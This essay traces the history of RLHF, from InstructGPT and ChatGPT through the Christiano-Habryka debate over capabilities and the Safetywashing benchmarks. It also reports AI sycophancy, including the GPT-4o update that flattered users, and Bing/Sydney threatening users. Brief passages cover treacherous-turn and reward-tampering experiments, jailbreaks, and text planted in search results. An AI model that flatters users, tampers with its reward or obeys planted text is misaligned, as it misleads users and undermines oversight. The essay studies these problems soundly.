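Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, was studying the same question. Askell, Bai and colleagues treated a helpful, honest and harmless chatbot as a test case for alignment research in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They found that simple alignment measures helped larger models more, without reducing large models' performance, and that learning from rankings worked much better than imitation.

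Bai and colleagues then applied RLHF to models of several sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Small models paid a severe "alignment tax", meaning that they did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with a few. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues saw no reason not to combine alignment training with teaching a model commercially valuable skills.

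"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" found that RLHF generally did not lower large models' scores on standard language tests. It did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but larger reward models performed better across different mixtures of training data for the two. For a company planning to sell its largest models, these results removed one of the main business objections to RLHF, that it would make models less capable. However, the tests measured ordinary abilities in models far less capable than current ones, so how much performance would be lost in making very powerful AI safe remained an open question.

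### Why OpenAI put it in the product

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for API customers, after more than a year in beta. In the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said it aimed to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and called this the first use of its alignment research in its product. It mentioned customers' prompts and raters' preferences as well as truthfulness and toxicity.

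Safety and usefulness were hard to separate in this case. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gives the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might start explaining gravity and the Big Bang, which an alignment researcher could call misaligned and a customer would call useless. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back.

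Ouyang and colleagues wrote that any technique with a high alignment tax might not be adopted, and OpenAI gave the same warning about techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about. They saw this as more than a commercial problem, because people would have a reason to use an unaligned model if the aligned one were less capable. They also valued RLHF as a component of several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, and they wanted to learn how it worked with real customers.

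The models OpenAI made the default in January 2022 used the same human feedback data as the ones in the paper, but a slightly different training method. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, one of the deployed models, davinci-002, learned by imitating demonstrations and highly rated answers from other models. Only its successor, davinci-003, used reinforcement learning against a reward model. So OpenAI's paying customers got models trained on human feedback before they got models trained with RLHF in the strict sense. OpenAI seems to have wanted the benefits of human ratings without being committed to one training method.

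Product improvement is a good explanation for why OpenAI deployed human feedback, but a poor one for why it funded the research. The research began more than three years before OpenAI had an API to improve, and its leaders had already written down their safety reasons for doing it. The long beta, the emphasis on customers' prompts and the effort to remove drops in scores on public tests all suggest that OpenAI would not have made a less useful model its default. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have deployed human feedback for its usefulness alone, because it published no sales figures or internal deliberations with the launch, and companies have reasons to advertise their concern for safety.

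### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) describes it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on somewhat different data. OpenAI started from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote both sides of conversations, aided by suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their chats with the model, and the company repeated the reinforcement-learning stage several times.

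OpenAI said it released ChatGPT to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs, but acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers.

By then, RLHF was no longer mainly the alignment team's work. Kara Manke of UC Berkeley reports that John Schulman led the reinforcement-learning team that developed ChatGPT. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2024, Schulman was leading the post-training team. The ChatGPT acknowledgements include several InstructGPT researchers, among them Leike and Lowe.

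MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and reports that Microsoft was building the technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. People still dispute how much of this success was due to RLHF and how much to the free chat window. The success came too late to explain OpenAI's original decision to use RLHF, but it better explains why competitors who had not yet adopted the method would want to.

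### What post-training learns from now

The original RLHF method combined human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers have since learned to use some of these parts without the others.

*Direct Preference Optimization (2023)* removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage. The mathematics behind it starts from the first part of the InstructGPT formula. The model that maximises it satisfies

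$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Reward-model training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels out. Developers can therefore put the right-hand side into the reward model's training formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the 2023 experiments, this matched or beat standard RLHF at summarising and at answering single messages, and it was much simpler to run. It made human preferences cheaper to use, but it did not replace them.

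In December 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback that replaces some of the human judgments used in RLHF. A model compares answers for harmlessness according to a written list of principles chosen by people. In the first version, people still compared answers for helpfulness. Anthropic called the whole process alignment, even though no person had rated the answers for harm.

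Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, so for many tasks it needs no model of anyone's preferences.

| Method | Who or what judges the answers | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | People, in the original version | No | No |
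| Constitutional AI (2022) | People for helpfulness, an AI for harmlessness | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | An automatic check | Usually no | Yes |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, combined several of these to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It used automatic checks to train the model on mathematics, coding and other problems with clear answers. In a later round, it kept those checks for reasoning tasks and added reward models for general requests, which have no simple rule for judging answers. DeepSeek described the earlier round as teaching the model to reason and the later one as aligning it with human preferences to make it more helpful and harmless. R1 is one model from early 2025, so its recipe is only a rough guide to what other companies do now.

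Human preferences, or an AI's imitation of them, remain useful for tone, open-ended writing and deciding when to refuse, because a program can't easily check any of these. Such tasks made up a large part of what OpenAI's customers asked for in the InstructGPT data. But some of the most valuable post-training, such as training on code, can now use rewards that have little to do with alignment in name or purpose. A company's growing spending on post-training is therefore a poor measure of its spending on RLHF, and an even worse measure of its spending on alignment research.

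## Whether RLHF research was capabilities work

The record suggests that the people who developed RLHF did so for safety reasons. They wrote those reasons down years before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Christiano wanted to move on to methods, such as amplification, that had even less commercial appeal. Alignment researchers still disagree about the effect of the work. Critics say that RLHF made AI profitable sooner, which drew in money and left less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

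Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF research was capabilities work in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed his response in the comments, and the two eventually argued over how many weeks of preparation time had been lost because of ChatGPT.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano thought researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in how RLHF might fail if nobody has built it, especially while existing models fail in much simpler ways. Building it also let researchers test their predictions, and he believed the safety community relied too heavily on weak arguments. More ambitious proposals need the same parts. Debate, for example, also trains a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, so somebody had to show this was affordable.

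He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' income, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could do quite a lot. By the time it did matter, companies would have developed it anyway. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so they had probably contributed only a small part of its progress.

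Christiano also argued that delaying RLHF would have made later progress faster. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less in them. Once they noticed their mistake, investment would have risen quickly from a lower level, making progress more abrupt. Christiano thought this would cancel most of the benefit of going slower. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen late, when researchers could study systems that showed dangerous behaviour, so he thought losing a week in 2018 mattered little.

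Much depends on that last assumption. *A note about differential technological development* disputes this kind of reasoning on the grounds that developing a new theoretical framework is largely serial work, which extra people can't speed up. In the worst case, finishing the framework requires a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version. An early week of such work is worth as much as a late one. Christiano thought researchers had a good chance of aligning moderately superhuman AI without resolving the most confusing questions, so he had less reason to worry about this. His argument about delay also assumes that companies would rush to catch up, though they could choose not to.

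### How many weeks ChatGPT cost

All the figures in this exchange are informal guesses from early 2023. Habryka believed that RLHF had removed a barrier to commercial use. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

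Christiano at first thought it unreasonable to credit ChatGPT with $10 billion of AI investment. He argued that if one product deserved that much credit, then GPT-3, Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and other factors of similar importance would together account for far more than the actual variation in AI investment. In reply, Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, guessed that it varied by about half from year to year, and attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of the amount attributed to products, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far.

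Christiano then pointed out a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, their squares add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because, in billions of dollars,

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

An extra $10 billion would increase Habryka's total by 2–5%, and Christiano was happy to accept that. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

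Habryka thought these dollars were three to five times as harmful as the average dollar of AI investment, because more of them would go directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more, and arrived at 8–16 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for half of that, its share was four to eight weeks. He also worried that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the existing AGI companies and would make regulation harder.

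Christiano later guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on both RLHF and early language models, sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days in total (0.3% of three and a half years is about four days). He acknowledged that this is in some sense a lot for one person.

The total for AI investment may be the least reliable number in the exchange. Another commenter doubted that the biggest companies could hire fast enough to spend that much, and guessed that they spent about $50 billion combined. If that were the whole market, $10 billion would be 20% of it, and Christiano's conversion would give eight to ten weeks instead of one or two. But it would also be harder to believe that a single product had added $10 billion to a market that small.

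### What RLHF changed in the product

By the end, most of the disagreement was about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the model-written answers that davinci-002 imitated had received 7 out of 7 from raters. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two and called the difference real but modest.

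Scale AI tested davinci-002 and davinci-003 on sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. When the prompt included four examples, davinci-002 got 91.6% right and davinci-003 got 87.2%. Without examples, davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than davinci-002's, and about as good as davinci-002's with examples. Davinci-003 could also write rhyming poems, which davinci-002 mostly could not, but its summaries were about 65% longer. Scale AI was hardly neutral, since it had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for davinci-003, but it did publish the result that favored davinci-002.

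Davinci-002 could already classify the reviews if someone showed it how, so RLHF seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. The new model offered little to programmers who knew how to write a prompt, but a great deal to members of the public who simply asked a question. So Christiano could be right about what the models could do, and Habryka about what companies could sell. Rhyming looks more like a new ability, but OpenAI had said its models might differ in training data, so RLHF may not be the cause.

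Comparing davinci-002 with davinci-003 shows roughly what reinforcement learning added, but it leaves out part of what RLHF research contributed. Davinci-002 was itself trained on answers that people had rated, a by-product of the same line of work. The comparison therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have sold if nobody had studied human feedback.

Many people did not know about the difference at the time. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, one participant accuses OpenAI of misleading people into believing, for ten months of 2022, that davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Another replies that OpenAI did not explicitly lie, but its documentation made the mistake easy and it did little to correct it. Some of that year's praise and criticism of RLHF was therefore about imitation training.

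Several commenters thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and had a convenient chat window. They pointed out that davinci-002 had been available to developers for months without causing much excitement. But davinci-002 lacked both the chat window and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its obscurity which of them mattered. Davinci-003 had reinforcement learning but no chat window, and would have made a better test if OpenAI had not released it two days before ChatGPT.

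In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the next-best alternative to RLHF had produced something no company could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the imitation badly, because Bing repeated itself in a way that davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that without RLHF, Bing would continue to fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

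Bing is one case, and the account of its training was a guess. Bing also searched the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting text in its search results. But the case points to a gap in tests like Scale AI's, which measure average performance on ordinary tasks. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares about the worst thing it will say when thousands of people are provoking it. RLHF may improve the average answer only modestly and still prevent many of the worst ones. If so, part of RLHF's commercial value in 2023 came from making models less harmful, and "capabilities work" would not describe that part well.

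### Whether someone else would have done it

Habryka saw little sign that RLHF was inevitable. GPT-3 had been public for more than two years when ChatGPT came out, and he said that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which he did not count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language, also worked on Sparrow, so Sparrow is not an independent case either.

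Christiano's main example was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement-learning specialist who moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would have developed RLHF or something just as good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing a commercial barrier. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

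The commercial appeal of RLHF was obvious once OpenAI published its results. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to the paper, recommended it even to people interested only in capabilities, because a small model had matched one about 100 times its size. This appeal makes it likely that others would have copied RLHF by 2022, but not that they would have invented it.

According to Habryka, Christiano had earlier doubted that RLHF could matter so much commercially, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. If he was right, companies' lack of interest in a kind of safety research is poor evidence that it has no commercial value.

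Later developments make it seem more likely that companies would eventually have used reinforcement learning on language models without RLHF research. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the single InstructGPT recipe of 2022–2023 gave way to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, and then to recipes that combine many specialist models. Mathematics and coding gave companies a reason to use reinforcement learning that was unrelated to human preferences. But they may have been able to move so quickly because they already had staff and software from years of RLHF. In that case, the capabilities externality is larger than an estimate based on ChatGPT's success would suggest.

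One reader argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because RLHF was bound to happen, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters. By the reader's logic, he said, scaling up language models would have had no effect on progress towards AGI, because somebody would have done it eventually. He added that one would still have to weigh any harm from the work against its benefit.

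A simple formula shows why the first half of the dilemma fails. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by $d$ years, and each of those years brought a benefit $b$ and a harm $h$. Then

$$\text{net effect} = (b - h)\,d.$$

The more inevitable RLHF was, the smaller $d$ is. A smaller $d$ reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it can't turn a net benefit into a net harm.

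However, Christiano uses inevitability to argue that the harm was small while also claiming that the benefit was significant, which works only if the harm and the benefit came at different times. He believed roughly that safety researchers were learning from RLHF before it was worth much commercially, and that companies would have built it anyway by the time it became valuable. He also thought it was good to steer companies away from cruder methods that gave them no reward function to adjust. ChatGPT is the difficult case for this view because it came out when RLHF was already valuable and few other labs had it.

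Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a smaller version of GPT-3, and had underestimated the size of model they needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on methods that worked at a smaller scale. He found this the most convincing argument that his work had made little difference.

### Judgements since 2023

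More recent judgments are often harsher, but also broader. In *OpenAI mojo* (2024), Branwen notes that people have often criticised safety research for advancing capabilities, with RLHF and the "ChatGPT moment" as the example. If the critics are right, companies that lose their safety researchers should become less inventive, which outsiders could try to check.

*What just happened?*, a retrospective on the past decade, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities and helped the three leading AGI companies advance in the name of safety. It concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research is now mostly meaningless. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (2026) makes the same criticism of technical safety research in general ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It also says that the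 top labs have similar capabilities despite significant differences in safety. This is weak evidence against the idea that safety work gives a company a technical lead, although labs may copy one another too quickly for any lead to last.

Much of *What just happened?* concerns what safety-minded people did with their careers, of which RLHF was only a part, so one can accept most of it and still think that RLHF as a method made little difference. Christiano himself had said in 2023 that the stronger case for harm was that such people had helped to train language models at all. Their career choices bear on crowding out because someone who leaves alignment research to train larger models is no longer available for interpretability research, whether or not RLHF is profitable.

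### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Some people in the field think safety researchers should leave RLHF to product teams and study what it fails to fix, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. They argue that companies will train on human feedback anyway, because they want products that do what customers ask. This argument doesn't depend on how much ChatGPT sped up AI development.

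This advice would have been bad in 2017, when no such product teams existed and most machine-learning researchers thought human feedback was too expensive. It makes more sense now that companies have adopted RLHF, but it has exceptions. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety organisation, tried to make its reward model's error rate extremely low, which a company might not bother to do if its customers were satisfied with good average performance.

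By 2023, Christiano's priorities were fairly close to this. He rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He wanted more work on failures too rare to appear in the training data, on questions whose answers people can't easily judge, and on cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out. Another commenter, who doubted that RLHF had sped up commercialisation much, said that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would basically be a capabilities paper. So people who disagree about the effects of past RLHF research can still agree on much of what safety researchers should do next.

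Alternatives to RLHF research can advance capabilities too. Christiano also wanted small-scale examples of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well. One critic imagined an experiment that punishes an agent whenever it comes close to tampering with its reward, but also rewards it for exploring. The agent behaves well for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, then takes over the reward in a single episode. This would give researchers their example, but it would also show that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable. Christiano thought researchers could avoid most of these capability advances by giving a weak system a motive to misbehave, without looking for new abilities.

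The proposal separates the easily measured job from the one that is harder to measure, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. It also leaves the product revenue with the product teams, so someone else has to be willing to fund the remaining work.

### A product people will buy

Habryka worries that RLHF brought powerful AI closer. Jessica Dai, who is sceptical of much of the talk about extinction, instead argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023) that companies' alignment research mostly solves the ordinary problem of building something people will pay for. She calls it "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to the focus groups that companies have long used to design and market products.

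Her argument is partly about whose values the training uses. OpenAI and Anthropic both aimed for models that were helpful, honest and harmless. These are sensible goals for a chatbot, and Anthropic advertised them prominently, but it is easier to choose values that make a product generally useful than values that would prevent a catastrophe, and easier to average people's opinions than to deal seriously with their disagreements. A company that wants to sell one model to many kinds of customers also has a reason to restrict the model's behaviour as little as possible.

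She also argues that preference training mainly makes a chatbot sound good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they used no slurs but produced stereotypes, "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", who were both shy, studious and struggling with their parents' high expectations. Some of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude also favored the answer that "indicates" or "implies" good intentions, which is a judgment about how the answer appears.

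Dai and Habryka agree that RLHF is commercially useful, but Dai says it does little to shape a model's fundamental capabilities, which were the original reason for fearing extinction. If she is right, RLHF can be product work without being capabilities work in the narrower sense of making the underlying model more powerful. Its profits could still pay for more powerful models, which is what worries Habryka.

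Dai doesn't want the companies to stop, and she accepts that these methods may help with some real harms. But she is suspicious that the main directions in alignment research happen to suit product development so well. Selection could explain much of that. Researchers at OpenAI were interested in amplification and debate as well as RLHF, and the company chose for its products the one that worked on existing models and that customers liked. The best-known alignment methods could become the profitable ones this way without anyone disguising anything. Selection of this kind would still worry Dai, because a company that chooses its methods this way has little commercial reason to develop ones that customers wouldn't notice.

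## What training for usefulness corrects and what it leaves

If a company has little reason to develop methods that customers wouldn't notice, it matters how many dangers customers notice. Ordinary improvements to a product may also make it safe, in which case little else would need funding and a research portfolio that favoured product work would do little harm.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea by checking whether models that score higher on capability tests also score higher on safety tests. The title is the paper's term for presenting general capability progress as safety progress.

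### Which safety scores rise with ability

Ren and colleagues started with 12 common benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

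$$c_i = \sum_j v_j B_{ij},$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $v_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

In the last step they ranked the models by capabilities score, ranked them again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. If no models are tied, the measure is

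$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. Ren and colleagues express the results as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

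| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | More correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
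| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More failed attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

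MT-Bench is the closest of these to what RLHF trains for. Its scores also had a 79.8% correlation with training compute, so a company could expect a better score from a larger model even without new alignment research. At the opposite extreme, a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology, which makes the WMDP result close to true by definition, and few customers would pay for a model that knows less.

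Ren and colleagues concluded from the high figures for QuALITY and GPQA that much of scalable oversight is in effect capability work. That conclusion is broader than the figures justify, because they are good grounds for criticizing the benchmarks but weaker grounds for criticizing the research. Researchers use these question sets to check whether a weaker judge can get the right answer out of a stronger model. A stronger model will answer more of the questions by itself, but this doesn't show whether the judge could catch it giving a wrong answer on purpose.

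Whether a safety property improves with capability can depend as much on how researchers measure it as on the property itself. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Chat models' results on the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because the score also rewards being right. On a measure that leaves accuracy out, the correlation was 20.1%. For robustness, scores on an older test built from tricky sentences rose with capability (an 81.5% correlation), while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

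The study covered only openly available models from 2024 or earlier, the largest of them far weaker than today's. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 28.5% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%, even if one treats models from the same family as independent. The correlations also don't show what causes what. Companies that can afford large models may also spend more on safety training, which would make safety appear to come from size. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, including interpretability and trojans (hidden behaviours that appear only on a particular cue), so the comparison missed the failures that customers are least likely to notice.

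Later findings conflict on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant to sycophancy, while alignment tuning increased it. Ren and colleagues had found that more capable models were more sycophantic, including among base models (−65.6%), so alignment tuning can't fully explain their result. The tests may measure different things. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two sycophancy tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the test that mostly measures agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on the one that partly measures whether models side with people whom Reddit users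 had judged to be at fault.

### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy challenges the idea that customer demand makes AI safer, because many customers like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

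A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda u,$$

where $p$ is the main reward, $u$ is the reward from user ratings and $\lambda$ is the weight on those ratings. Let a frank answer score one point more than a flattering one on $p$, and two points less on $u$. Flattery then earns the higher total only if $2\lambda > 1-\lambda$, which means that $\lambda$ is above one third. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and two changes each add 0.2, either change would pass a test by itself. Together they bring $\lambda$ to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI's real mixture of signals is more complicated, and it gave no weights.

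Before the release, OpenAI tried several candidates on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update because its user metrics were good. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

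This resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which workers put their effort into the task their employer can measure. OpenAI could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and returning users, while the tone team had only an impression.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise, including praise for the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

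### Did the market correct the fault?

One reading is that the market worked, since customers complained about the product and got a better one in less than a week. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI also scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a model trained against a score may improve more on the score than in other ways. But a Stanford team working with Common Sense Media found progress on a related problem, judging GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. Anthropic also reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet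 5 than in its predecessor.

The other reading is that the market corrected only what users could see. OpenAI replaced the update that people were mocking with the March version, which was also sycophantic, but less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

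Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The cases don't prove that flattery caused the crises, some of which might have happened anyway. But OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress, and complaints were unlikely to reveal it, because people who believe a chatbot's praise see no reason to complain. When OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

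Ratings and return visits favoured the flattering version, so a company that looked only at those would have kept it. OpenAI withdrew it because of public embarrassment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, but the company would still be aiming to satisfy users.

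Commercial pressure soon pushed the other way. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later said that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time OpenAI retired it in February 2026, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes users revolting again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. This doesn't mean that OpenAI restored the old level of sycophancy, since a model can be warm and still tell people they are wrong. But companies keep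 getting feedback that mixes warmth with sycophancy, so they have to separate the two deliberately.

### How much flattery people want

Experiments on what users prefer seem to contradict each other. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In another experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one ended up about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more willing to use the model again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy.

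*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people did not want more sycophancy. Its 1,500 participants made choices in areas such as investing and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's first inclination. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic increased this difference to 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and weaker evidence suggested that they were less willing to use it again. A comparison with 54 other models showed no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

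One explanation for both results is that people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred a chatbot about as sycophantic as current products to a franker one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, people preferred an ordinary chatbot to an exaggeratedly sycophantic one. The experiments covered different kinds of decisions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, competition would discourage updates like the one in April 2025 but would not push companies towards franker models.

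The flattery that competition leaves in place may also do less harm than it sounds, at least for some decisions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination on average, although 82% of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot flattered people but also gave them information they hadn't considered. Asking a chatbot about an investment may have different effects from asking it who was right in a quarrel.

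The preference data used in RLHF may be less to blame than critics assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human judgements. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

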